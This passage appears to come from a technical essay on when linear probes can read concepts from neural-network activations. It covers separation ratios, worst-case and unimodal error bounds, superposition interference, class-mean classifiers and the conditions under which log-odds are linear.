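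*Minimax Probability Machine* (Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues) turned this bound into a method for training classifiers. The method chooses the direction with the largest κ, which gives the lowest worst-case error rate when only the means and covariances are known. If both classes are Gaussian, the same direction and threshold minimize the higher of the two classes' error rates, which is then Φ(−κ).

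| κ | d′, if the spreads are equal | Error in each class, worst case | Error in each class, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 10% | 0.13% |

The guarantee is weak. At κ = 1 the error rate can be as high as 50 per cent, and guaranteeing 1 per cent requires a κ of about 10, compared with 2.3 for Gaussian classes. Means and covariances alone cannot give a better bound. In the worst case, a fraction 1/(1 + κ²) of a class's inputs lie at the threshold or just past it, and the rest are bunched slightly beyond the mean, on the side away from the threshold. This distribution has two clumps, so assuming that each class has a single peak rules it out and gives a tighter bound. An experimenter who saw data like this would also move the threshold to reduce the errors on one of the classes, so the bound overstates the error of the best probe for any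 given dataset.

Lanckriet and colleagues compared the guarantee with accuracy on held-out data for five standard datasets, none of which involve neural networks. Their guaranteed accuracies equal κ²/(1 + κ²), so we can solve for κ and calculate the accuracy that Gaussian classes would have.

| Dataset | Guaranteed accuracy | Implied κ | Accuracy if Gaussian | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
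| Twonorm (artificial) | 80.2% | 2.0 | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 2.3 | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 1.3 | 90.5% | 85.4% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 0.7 | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 1.3 | 90.1% | 75.1% |

On four of the five datasets, the Gaussian figure is within about five percentage points of the test accuracy, while the guarantee is 13 to 43 points below it. So κ usually predicted accuracy much better than the worst case would suggest. The sonar data are the exception. One possible reason is that κ was calculated from estimated means and covariances, whereas the theorem in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) assumes that the true ones are known. A κ calculated from too few examples can be much too high, and the accuracy derived from it is then no longer guaranteed.

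### Spread in directions the probe ignores

Marks's second condition was that each class's variance along any direction should not be too large relative to the difference between the class means. The bound requires a much weaker condition, because the only variances in κ(w) are those along w.

Suppose the activation has two coordinates, the standard deviation in each class is 1 along the first and 100 along the second, and Δμ = (4, 0). The standard deviation along the second coordinate is 25 times the distance between the means, so Marks's condition fails badly. But a probe that uses only the first coordinate has κ = 2. If the classes are Gaussian, it is right 97.7 per cent of the time, and it would be just as accurate if the spread along the second coordinate were a thousand times larger.

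A good probe can exist even when the wide direction isn't perpendicular to the mean difference. If Δμ is (4, 3) instead, the probe that reads the first coordinate still has κ = 2. The part of the mean difference along the wide direction doesn't help, but the rest is as useful as before. Scoring along Δμ itself gives a κ of only 0.04, because the standard deviation in that direction is 60. Marks's stronger condition, that the variance is low in every direction, would prevent this. The mean difference would then be a good probe, and the researcher wouldn't need to know the covariance. Without that condition a good probe may exist, but finding it takes more than the two class means. A good probe is impossible only when all of Δμ lies in directions where the classes are wide.

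Marks wanted the condition in order to build a probe for a AND b from probes for a and b. This doesn't require low variance in every direction either. The AND probe uses the sum of the scores for a and b, and the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. So if the scores for a and b each have little spread, their sum does too.

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied networks trained without labels. They found that the variance along the directions that separate classes collapsed during training relative to the distance between the class means, even when the total variance stayed large. They also proved bounds on the error of classifiers trained on a few labelled examples, and the leading term in these bounds is the variance along those directions.

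Measures that divide by the total variance can therefore mislead. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) tracks how well a language model separates a concept at each layer by dividing the distance between the class means by the total within-class variance. By this measure, the clusters in the earlier example, 4σ apart in 4,096 dimensions, would look almost completely mixed, although κ = 2. A change in the measure between two layers could also come entirely from directions unrelated to the concept. The paper acknowledges that its measure ignores the direction of the variance. It avoids the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for direction, because that requires inverting a covariance matrix. In 4,096 dimensions this matrix has more than eight million distinct entries, and estimates of such large matrices are too unstable to invert without some correction.

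Measures of signal strength have a similar problem. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examines how language models represent numbers, including whether a linear probe can read a number's remainder after division by T. One can measure how strongly the number vectors repeat with period T by adding up the power at the relevant frequencies over all dimensions. The paper points out that this sum does not show which dimensions contain the periodic signal and which contain the variation within each class, so two sets of vectors with identical power at every frequency can have very different probe accuracies. Their ratios of between-class to within-class variance along the best direction can differ by a factor of up to T − 1 times the condition number of the within-class scatter (its largest variance along any direction divided by its smallest).

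### Where the spread comes from

Some of the variation along a probe has an obvious source, such as formality in the toy network. But a network that packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions produces spread even along well-chosen directions. Suppose that the activation is a sum of feature vectors Wⱼ with strengths xⱼ. The probe wᵢ for feature i then gives the score

wᵢᵀh = xᵢ·wᵢᵀWᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ·wᵢᵀWⱼ

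The second part is interference from the other features. With at most d features, the probes can make it zero if the feature vectors are linearly independent. With more than d features, some of the products wᵢᵀWⱼ must be nonzero, and the score of feature i varies with the other features in the text. Garg and colleagues stress that interference depends on the products between one feature's probe and another feature's vector. Two feature vectors can point in nearly the same direction with little interference, as long as each one's probe is nearly perpendicular to the other's vector.

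To estimate this spread, suppose that a million features have random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions and that each probe is the feature's own vector. Suppose also that 100 features are active in a typical text, each with strength 1. The dot product of two random unit vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√4096 = 1/64, so the interference from 100 features has a standard deviation of about 10/64, or 0.16. The feature itself adds 1, so κ is about 3.2. In general, κ is about ½√(d/k) when k features are active in d dimensions, regardless of the total number of features.

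With κ = 3.2, each of the million probes would have an error rate of roughly 0.07 per cent on a balanced test set. On a single text, that rate would produce nearly 700 false alarms, when only 100 features are actually present. A network therefore could not rely on these probes, with these thresholds, to identify the active features, even though each probe has a low error rate on its own test set. Some texts would also cause much more interference than is typical. If the 100 active features happen to be those whose vectors align best with a particular probe, their interference adds up to about 6, whereas the probe's own feature contributes 1.

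Garg and colleagues require each probe to be within ε of its feature's value on every combination of up to k active features, including these bad ones, so reading features linearly takes more neurons than storing them linearly. With k = 100, m = 1,000,000 and all the unknown constants set to 1, the bounds given earlier come to about 900 neurons for linear storage with a nonlinear decoder, and between 20,000 and 140,000 for linear readout.

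The upper bound comes from random vectors. If every product between different features is below ε/k, then k active features cannot interfere by more than ε in total, and random vectors satisfy this once d is of order k²·log m/ε². The lower bound must hold for any choice of vectors. The products wᵢᵀWⱼ form an m × m table whose rank is at most d, because the vectors have d dimensions. A theorem of Alon's shows that a square table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, any large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that there are enough such pairs that some probe gets more than ε/k of interference from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these push its score in the same direction, so a text with exactly k of those features active moves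 the score by more than ε.

Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to features that are either present or absent and probes that only have to classify them, so using thresholds doesn't avoid it. The bound doesn't apply to the weaker requirement of reaching a given κ. In the random arrangement, a κ of 3 takes about 36 dimensions per active feature, so the total grows in proportion to k instead of k². This is because κ averages over the texts in a dataset, and the bad combinations of features are rare. A high κ is therefore compatible with probes that fail completely on unusual texts. How often they fail depends on which features occur together, and a trained network may well arrange its features better than at random.

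### Classifying by the class means

Much of the research on language models uses the mean difference as the probe, with averages estimated from a limited number of examples. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out how accurate this is. Their classifier averages m examples of concept a and m examples of concept b, then assigns a new input to whichever average is closer. They predict an error rate of Φ(−SNR) on new examples of a. In terms of means and covariances, the main terms of the signal-to-noise ratio are

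SNR = ½·(‖Δμ‖² + (tr Σb − tr Σa)/m) / √(tr(Σa²)/m + ΔμᵀΣbΔμ/m + ΔμᵀΣaΔμ)

Here tr Σ is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, or the total variance of the class. (Sorscher and colleagues divide the top and bottom by tr Σa, which doesn't change the ratio.)

The first term, ‖Δμ‖², is the signal, which is the squared distance between the true class means. The second term is the bias. The expected squared distance between the average of m examples and the true mean is tr Σ/m, so the average of a very varied class tends to be further from new examples of both classes. The classifier therefore assigns too many new examples of the more varied class to the other class. The effect can be large. With one example of each flower, a network distinguishing prairie gentians from plumbagos correctly classified 87 per cent of the gentians but only 44 per cent of the plumbagos.

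The term tr(Σa²)/m depends on dimension. For a given total variance, it is smallest when the variance is spread evenly over many directions, because the deviation of a new example is then nearly perpendicular to the error in the average. Sorscher and colleagues measure dimension with the participation ratio (tr Σa)²/tr(Σa²), which is d for a cloud that is equally wide in all d directions and 1 for a cloud that varies along a single line. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, a later application to human brain recordings, includes another term for the overlap between the directions in which the two classes vary.

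The last two terms measure how much the classes vary along the line between their means. Only ΔμᵀΣaΔμ survives when m is very large, and the ratio becomes

SNR → ½·‖Δμ‖²/√(ΔμᵀΣaΔμ)

If both classes vary equally along the mean difference Δμ, this limit equals κ along Δμ. Averaging more examples cannot raise it. In the toy network it is 0.71, even though another probe separates the languages perfectly.

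Before that limit, estimation error can make the error rate high even when κ is large. Take two Gaussian classes in 4,096 dimensions with standard deviation σ in every direction and means 4σ apart, so that κ = 2. With the overlap term included, the formula gives an error rate of about 42 per cent for five examples of each class, 21 per cent for 100 and 5 per cent for 1,000, compared with 2.3 per cent in the limit. A researcher who used the mean difference with only a few examples would probably conclude that the network didn't represent the concept.

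Classes in real activations can be much better separated than this. Sorscher and colleagues tested ResNet50, an image network trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object, on pairs drawn from 1,000 other kinds that were absent from its training data. Classification by class means was right 98.6 per cent of the time on average with five examples of each kind, and 92.0 per cent with one. The formula closely matched the error rates for individual pairs, although the classes certainly don't have the ellipsoidal shapes that the theory assumes. It also worked on recordings from 168 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, where accuracy with five examples was 84 per cent. An error rate of 1.4 per cent corresponds to an SNR of about 2.2, and averages of only five examples usually give a lower SNR than the true means would. So for a typical pair of object categories in this network, κ along the mean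 difference is probably above 2.

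## Whether each class has a single peak

Marks proposed requiring each class to have a single peak, which lowers the worst-case error rate from 20 to 8.9 per cent at a separation ratio of κ = 2. But this condition is hard to reconcile with a network that represents several concepts well at once.

### Slices and projections

For a single number, unimodality has one generally accepted definition, which Dharmadhikari and Jogdeo (1976), in *Multivariate Unimodality*, attribute to Khintchine. A distribution is unimodal if its cumulative distribution function is convex below some point M, called the mode, and concave above it. The density then never falls before M and never rises after it. Flat stretches are allowed, so a uniform distribution is unimodal.

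The idea of a single peak can be extended to vectors in several ways that are not equivalent. Koike and Hofert (2020), in *Modality for Scenario Analysis and Maximum Likelihood Allocation*, define three versions using the regions where the density is above a given level. In the weakest version, each region must be connected. In star unimodality, each region must contain the straight line from a fixed centre to any of its points. In convex unimodality, each region must contain the straight line between any two of its points, which is equivalent to the density having a single peak along every straight line (*Codifference as a measure of dispersion and dependence for mixture models*, 2025).

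A linear probe projects the activations, grouping together all those with the same score, so the distribution of its scores is not the density along a line. Dharmadhikari and Jogdeo examine a definition based on projections, linear unimodality, which requires every weighted sum wᵀh to have a unimodal distribution.

A class can have a single peak along every line through the space but two peaks when projected onto a line. In one example, 90 per cent of the inputs are spread evenly over the triangle with corners (0, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the other 10 per cent are spread evenly over a square of side 0.1 centred on (0.8, 0), inside the triangle near its tip. The density is highest in the square, and both shapes are convex, so the class is convex unimodal. But the output of a probe that reads the first coordinate has one peak at 0, where the triangle is tallest, and another at the square.

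Every projection of a class can also be unimodal when the class itself has no single peak. If a class is spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, its projection onto any line is uniform, because slices of equal thickness cut equal areas from the surface. Every projection is therefore unimodal about the centre of the sphere, even though no inputs lie there. Dharmadhikari and Jogdeo call this projection-based definition of unimodality "somewhat unnatural" because it allows cases where the density isn't highest at the centre.

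Checking the coordinates one at a time is not enough either. Koike and Hofert describe a distribution over three equal squares arranged corner to corner along a diagonal, with the middle square twice as dense as the others. Each coordinate has a single peak, but the projection onto the diagonal has three, and the density falls to zero between them. A researcher who looked only at histograms of individual neurons would miss the three peaks.

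If a class has a log-concave density, its projection onto any line has a single peak. A density f is log-concave if log f is a concave function, as it is for Gaussian distributions and for uniform distributions on convex regions. *Recent progress in log-concave density estimation* (Samworth, 2017) reviews the main properties. The region where f exceeds any given level is convex, and by a theorem of Prékopa's, every projection is also log-concave. The single peak follows because a concave function of one variable cannot rise again after falling. However, log-concavity excludes heavy-tailed distributions, even those with one obvious peak.

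| Definition | What must hold | Does every projection have one peak? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Regions above any level are connected | Not always |
| Star | They contain the line from a fixed centre to each point | Not always |
| Convex | They contain the line between any two points | Not always |
| Linear | Every projection is unimodal | Yes, by definition |
| Log-concave | The log of the density is concave | Yes |

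### What a single peak is worth

For error rates, only the scores need to be unimodal. The resulting bounds contain the factor 4/9, which comes from another result of Khintchine's. Any variable X that is unimodal about 0 is a mixture of flat blocks, each with one end at 0. A block of length c > t has a fraction 1 − t/c of its probability beyond t, and its mean square is c²/3. To put as much probability as possible beyond t, use blocks of one length c and put the rest of the probability at 0. If X has mean square s², the blocks must have total weight 3s²/c², so the probability beyond t is

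(3s²/c²)·(1 − t/c)

This is largest at c = 3t/2, where it equals (4/9)·s²/t². Gauss proved this bound in 1823, and it is 4/9 of Chebyshev's bound.

Vysochanskii and Petunin extended the bound to distances from any point, not just the mode, provided that t is at least √(8/3) times s. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, use this to get a one-sided version. Let Z be a score's distance from its class mean in standard deviations, towards the threshold. The variable Z + 1/κ has mean square 1 + 1/κ², and it must reach κ + 1/κ for an error to occur. Substituting these values gives

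error ≤ (4/9)/(1 + κ²), for κ ≥ √(5/3) ≈ 1.29

Ion and colleagues also prove sharp bounds under other assumptions. With the Gaussian error rate added for comparison, these give:

| Assumption about each class's scores | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 | κ needed for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 10% | 9.9 |
| Symmetric | 50% | 12.5% | 5.6% | 7.1 |
| Unimodal | 33.3% | 8.9% | 4.4% | 6.6 |
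| Unimodal, with the mode at the mean | 21.5% | 8.5% | 4.3% | 6.6 |
| Unimodal and symmetric | 21.1% | 5.6% | 2.5% | 4.7 |
| Gaussian | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.13% | 2.3 |

Marks also wanted the mode to be at the mean, but at κ = 2 this lowers the bound only from 8.9 to 8.5 per cent. Symmetry lowers the bound more because it rules out the lopsided shape of the worst unimodal case. In that case, at κ = 2, about 73 per cent of the class sits in a spike half a standard deviation from the mean, on the side away from the threshold. The other 27 per cent forms a long flat tail, a third of which lies beyond the threshold.

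The separation ratio matters more than any of these assumptions. Raising κ from 2 to 3 with no assumption about shape lowers the bound to 10 per cent, which is nearly as good as assuming unimodality at κ = 2. Even with unimodality, the bound falls only as 1/κ². The bound for log-concave classes is much lower at high κ because their tails shrink exponentially. A class with exponentially distributed scores, with the long tail towards the threshold, has an error rate of 5.0 per cent at κ = 2 and 0.09 per cent at κ = 6, where unimodality alone guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1.2 per cent.

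The new bound brings the guarantees much closer to the test accuracies that Lanckriet and colleagues measured. The guaranteed accuracy rises to 91.2 per cent on the artificial data and 83.7 per cent on the ionosphere data, both within five percentage points of test accuracy. On the sonar data the guarantee is 83.2 per cent, about eight points above test accuracy, so either the sonar scores were not unimodal or the estimate of κ was too high.

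Ion and colleagues apply the same bound to AUROC. If both classes have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 4.9 apart, so that κ is about 2.45, the bound guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.966, compared with 0.9997 for Gaussian classes. For AUROC, the bound requires the difference between the scores of two random inputs, one from each class, to be unimodal. This isn't always true when both classes are unimodal, but it is true when one is unimodal and the other is log-concave, by a theorem of Ibragimov's that Samworth quotes.

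### Good probes without it and bad probes with it

A linear probe can work well even when each class has more than one peak. Suppose that the scores without the concept form two equal Gaussian clusters centred on −6 and −2, and those with it form two equal clusters centred on 2 and 6, all with standard deviation 0.5. Each class has two distinct peaks, but a threshold at 0 is wrong only about once in 60,000 inputs. However, κ is only 1.94, because the distance between the two clusters in each class counts as spread within the class. The general bound therefore allows an error rate as high as 21 per cent.

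Unimodal classes do not guarantee a good probe either. Suppose that inputs without the concept are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, and inputs with it over a sphere of radius 2 with the same centre. Every projection of either class onto a line is unimodal, and distance from the centre identifies the concept perfectly. Yet the best linear probe is only 62.5 per cent accurate on balanced data, because its threshold, at a distance of 1 from the centre, classifies all of the inner sphere correctly but only a quarter of the outer one.

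A flat boundary can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap, but even log-concave classes can overlap almost completely. If two Gaussian classes have means a tenth of a standard deviation apart, a classifier can tell them apart with at most 52 per cent accuracy.

### How other features split a class

The main difficulty already appeared in Marks's four-cluster model, where the inputs for which a is true form two clusters, one for each value of b. These merge into a single peak only if their centres are close enough. If the centres are at −m and m, measured in standard deviations along the line between them, and b is true half the time, the density's second derivative at the midpoint is proportional to m² − 1. The midpoint is therefore a peak if m is below 1 and a valley if m is above 1. Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The Topography of Multivariate Normal Mixtures*, show that all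 the peaks of a Gaussian mixture lie on a "ridgeline". For two clusters with the same covariance, this is the line between their centres, so there are no peaks elsewhere.

With general covariance, 2m is the Mahalanobis distance between the two clusters, so m is the best value of κ for b. The inputs where a is true therefore have a single peak only if m is at most 1, which means that even the best probe for b is wrong at least 15.9 per cent of the time. By the same argument, the classes of b have single peaks only if the best probe for a is wrong at least that often. So Marks's two conditions, single peaks and well-separated classes, cannot both hold for two features that vary independently and are each true half the time.

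If b is rarer, a second peak still appears, but only at a larger κ for b. When b is true for 1 per cent of inputs, that happens once κ exceeds about 2.04. Log-concavity fails at a smaller κ. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a multidimensional log-concave density* (2008) notes that a mixture of two Gaussians with the same variance is log-concave only if their centres are at most two standard deviations apart, whatever their proportions.

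Each additional binary feature can double the number of peaks in a class. If a network represents ten other balanced binary features, independent of one another and each with κ above 1 along its own perpendicular direction, each class of a has 1,024 peaks. A compound concept can have a class with several peaks even with only two features, since the inputs where a AND b is false form three clusters.

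A class of French texts could have two peaks, one for recipes and one for court judgments. A researcher could restore the single peak by collecting only recipes, without changing how the network represents French. The condition can therefore fail because the network represents other concepts clearly, and whether it holds depends on how varied the dataset is.

### Holding the other features fixed

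One repair, suggested by the four-cluster model, is to require a single peak only among inputs that agree on every other feature. The error bound still holds in every group, and therefore for the whole class, if a single threshold has each group's mean score on the correct side and at least κ of that group's standard deviations away. In the example with clusters at −6, −2, 2 and 6, every centre is at least four standard deviations from the threshold, so the unimodal bound is 2.6 per cent, compared with the 21 per cent obtained from the whole classes.

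The provision about the threshold is essential. Suppose the groups where a is true are centered at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and those where a is false at (1, 0) and (0, 1). No linear probe can separate this XOR arrangement, even if each group has a single peak and is very narrow. The condition on shape therefore has to come with a condition on how the groups are arranged, such as a constant shift when a changes.

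With many features, most groups in a typical dataset would be empty or contain a single input. The researcher also needs to know which features to hold fixed. If the network distinguishes recipes from court judgments and nobody has labelled them, the group still has two peaks, and the researcher can't tell whether they come from the concept or from a feature missing from the list.

### Looking only along the probe

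The other fix is to require a single peak only in the scores wᵀh. The error bounds need only this, and checking it takes no labels for other features. The four-cluster model can also meet this condition. If μa and μb are perpendicular and the noise is equal in all directions, a probe along μa gives both clusters in each class the same average score, so their scores form a single Gaussian.

When the two vectors are not perpendicular, whether a class has a single peak can depend on the probe. Suppose each vector has length 8σ, the angle between them is 60 degrees, and all four combinations are equally common. Along the mean difference, which is μa, the two clusters where a is true are 4σ apart and form two peaks, and the best threshold gives an error rate of about 1.1 per cent. The discriminant direction is almost perpendicular to μb, so the same clusters are only 0.27σ apart along it and merge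 into one peak, and the error rate falls to about 0.02 per cent. Two peaks along the mean difference may therefore indicate that a better probe exists.

This repair doesn't work for a AND b. If the two vectors are perpendicular and each has length δ, the three false clusters have average scores of 0, δ/√2 and δ/√2 along the probe. Their scores form two peaks once δ exceeds about 3.7σ. At that distance the probe's error rate is about 7 per cent, so requiring a single peak would reject every probe for AND with a lower error rate in this model.

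Testing for a single peak is straightforward in one dimension. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) describes the dip test, which measures the distance between the data's cumulative distribution and that of the closest unimodal distribution, where distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. This distance is zero for a unimodal distribution and ¼ for two equal spikes. The test rejects unimodality if the distance is larger than chance would usually produce.

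The test is harder to interpret if the researcher chose the direction using the same data. *Rank-transformed subsampling*, a 2023 paper on tests that split the data at random, checks for unimodality in many dimensions with a "hunt and test" method, which uses one part of the data to select a direction and the rest to test it. The method then combines the results of many random splits, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on a single one. For a probe, the equivalent precaution is to plot scores only for inputs not used to train it.

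### Why one peak in a histogram is weak evidence

A histogram with one peak supports the error bound for that probe, but is weak evidence that the whole class forms one cluster. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. Roughly, a random projection adds up small contributions from many coordinates, and such sums tend to be Gaussian even when the data are not. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of the result for a fixed number of data points and a fixed dimension.

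In the four-cluster model, a class can have two peaks that random projections don't reveal. Suppose the two clusters where a is true are 8σ apart in 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between a random direction and the line joining their centres has a standard deviation of 1/64, so the clusters are only about 0.125σ apart along a typical random direction. A projection shows two peaks only if this cosine exceeds ¼, which is 16 standard deviations from zero. The chance of this is less than one in 10⁵⁰, so a researcher could plot a million random projections without seeing two peaks in any of them.

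Like a random direction, a good probe for a tends to hide b, because variation due to b would add noise to its scores. The clusters within a class can still be far apart in the full space, and the class mean, a common target for steering, can lie in the gap between them. To find such a split, a researcher has to search for directions that reveal it and then confirm it on new inputs, because when there are more dimensions than inputs, some direction will divide almost any sample into two groups.

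## Whether the classes share a covariance

In Marks's four-cluster model, every cluster has the same covariance matrix. If two Gaussian classes share a covariance matrix, no classifier is more accurate than the best linear probe. If their covariances differ, a curved boundary is usually more accurate, and the best linear probe may be inaccurate even when the activations contain plenty of information about the concept.

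### Gaussian classes, term by term

By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds that the concept is present, given the activation h, are

log p₁(h) − log p₀(h) + log(π/(1 − π))

where p₁ and p₀ are the densities of the classes with and without the concept, and π is the fraction of inputs with the concept. The most accurate classifier answers yes whenever this sum is positive. The log density of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ is −½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) − ½ log det Σ, plus a constant that is the same for every Gaussian. Multiplying this out for each class and subtracting gives five terms:

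| Term | Separate covariances | Shared covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic in h | −½hᵀ(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹)h | 0 |
| Linear in h | (Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀)ᵀh | (Σ⁻¹Δμ)ᵀh |
| Constant, from the means | −½(μ₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ₀⁻¹μ₀) | −½(μ₁ + μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ |
| Constant, from the spreads | −½ log(det Σ₁/det Σ₀) | 0 |
| Constant, from the class sizes | log(π/(1 − π)) | log(π/(1 − π)) |

When two Gaussian classes share a covariance, the term −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h appears in both log densities and cancels in the log-odds. The log-odds are then a weighted sum of the components of h plus a constant, and the weights are the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹Δμ. If the covariances differ, a quadratic term remains because no other term can cancel it, so the log-odds are linear only if the covariances are equal.

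Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) estimates the two means and one common covariance, then classifies with the formulas in the right-hand column. Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) estimates a covariance for each class and uses the middle column, so its boundary is a quadratic surface. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, derive the same formulas for language-model activations to steer along the gradient of the log-odds. They note that the mean difference is the right direction when both covariances are the identity matrix. This also holds when both are the same multiple of the identity.

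When the classes have different covariances, no single direction separates them best everywhere. At a point h, the log-odds rise fastest along Σ₁⁻¹(μ₁ − h) − Σ₀⁻¹(μ₀ − h), which changes with h. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) follows these directions from point to point, which gives curves instead of a straight axis. If one class is narrower than the other in every direction, the boundary is an ellipsoid around the narrower class.

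### Reading past correlated noise

As in the toy network, the mean difference can be a poor probe even when the covariances are equal. Suppose the activation has two coordinates that, within each class, have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Let the classes be Gaussian and equally common, with Δμ = (1, 0). A probe along the mean difference uses only the first coordinate, where the class means are one standard deviation apart, so its error rate is Φ(−½), or 30.9 per cent.

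The inverse covariance is

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.19) × [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1]

so the discriminant direction is proportional to (1, −0.9). The score h₁ − 0.9h₂ still differs by 1 between the class means, but its variance is 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The separation ratio κ rises from 0.5 to 1.15, and the error rate falls to 12.6 per cent.

The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so it can't detect the concept on its own. It helps because it predicts most of the noise in the first coordinate, which the probe can then subtract. A large probe weight on a coordinate therefore doesn't mean the coordinate changes with the concept.

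Multiplying the discriminant direction by the covariance of all the activations, with both classes pooled together, recovers the direction that does change. This covariance is Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, because the gap between the means adds to the overall spread. Its product with Σ⁻¹Δμ is a multiple of Δμ, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*

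Σ has to be estimated from data, and the estimate has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, this direction approaches the mean difference. Setting λ to the average variance per coordinate, which is 1 in the example, gives an error rate of 21.2 per cent even if Σ is known exactly. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces a tenth of the covariance with a multiple of the identity, which would raise the error rate in the example only to 13.1 per cent. The vectors that two papers report as discriminant directions can therefore differ noticeably.

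### Equal means and unequal spreads

Now suppose that the activation is a single number, distributed as N(0, 1) when the concept is absent and as N(0, 9) when it is present, with equal frequency. The linear term vanishes, and the log-odds are

(4/9)h² − log 3

This is positive when h is below −1.57 or above 1.57. Answering yes in those two regions and no everywhere else is right for 88 per cent of the inputs without the concept and 60 per cent of those with it, or about 74 per cent overall.

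A linear probe has only one threshold. The best it can do is answer yes above 1.57, which gives an overall accuracy of about 62 per cent. It classifies 94 per cent of the inputs without the concept correctly, but only 30 per cent of those with it.

Logistic regression, which trains a linear probe by minimizing log loss, would not find even this threshold. Because the class means are equal, the LEACE theorem implies that no linear probe can achieve lower log loss than a constant prediction, though one could still improve accuracy. With unlimited data, the trained weight is therefore zero and accuracy is 50 per cent. AUROC for this score is also ½, by symmetry.

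Adding dimensions makes the gap much larger. With ten independent coordinates of this kind, the quadratic rule, which compares the sum of their squares with a threshold, is right 99 per cent of the time. Any linear score with unit-length weights still has the distribution N(0, 1) in one class and N(0, 9) in the other, so the best linear probe stays at 62 per cent. But logistic regression would recover the quadratic rule if the experimenter supplied the squares of the coordinates as extra inputs.

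Unequal spreads matter much less when the means are far apart. If the classes are N(0, 1) and N(6, 9), again equally common, the quadratic rule assigns an input to the wider class when it is above 1.99 or below −3.49. So few inputs fall below −3.49 that a single threshold at 1.99 has almost the same error rate, 5.7 per cent. A good linear probe therefore exists, but LDA misplaces the threshold. It falsely assumes equal spreads and so puts the threshold halfway between the means, which raises the error rate to 8.0 per cent.

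For one concept in a language model, allowing a curved boundary seems to improve accuracy little. Zhu and Khalili trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The linear probe was 92.9 per cent accurate, and the quadratic probes were between 88.9 and 94.7 per cent accurate. This is weak evidence that the classes share a covariance, because the quadratic probes could curve the boundary in only a few directions, and because linear and quadratic probes can have similar accuracy even when the covariances are very different, if the class means are far apart.

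### The exact condition for linear log-odds

Linear log-odds don't require Gaussian classes. By Bayes' theorem, they are linear exactly when some w and b satisfy

p₁(h) = p₀(h)·exp(wᵀh + b)

at every h. In other words, reweighting the class without the concept by a factor that grows exponentially in one direction must give the class with it. The density p₀ can have almost any shape, as long as the reweighted density has a finite total. The constant b then makes that total equal 1.

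For a Gaussian p₀, multiplying by exp(wᵀh) moves the mean by Δμ = Σw and leaves the covariance unchanged, so w = Σ⁻¹Δμ again. But classes with different covariances can also meet the condition. For example, let p₀(h) = e^(−h) and p₁(h) = ½e^(−h/2) for h ≥ 0. These are exponential distributions with variances 1 and 4, and with equal class sizes the log-odds are h/2 − log 2.

The log-odds can also be linear when each class has several peaks. In the four-cluster model, each class of a has two clusters. If the noise is equal in all directions, μa and μb are perpendicular, and b is independent of a, then the coordinate along μb has the same distribution in both classes and cancels from the ratio of their densities. This leaves a ratio of two Gaussians with the same variance, so the log-odds are linear however far apart the clusters are.

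Two classes can share a covariance and each have a single peak, yet have log-odds that are not linear. For example, the Laplace distributions ½e^(−|h|) and ½e^(−|h − 4|) have the same variance and one peak each. Their log-odds are −4 for h below 0, rise linearly to 4 at h = 4, and stay there. A linear probe trained on these classes would keep increasing its log-odds beyond h = 4, although the true log-odds are constant there.

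| Classes | One peak each | Same covariance | Linear log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) | Yes | No | No |
| Exponential, means 1 and 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Four distant clusters, μa perpendicular to μb | No | Yes | Yes |
| Laplace, means 0 and 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

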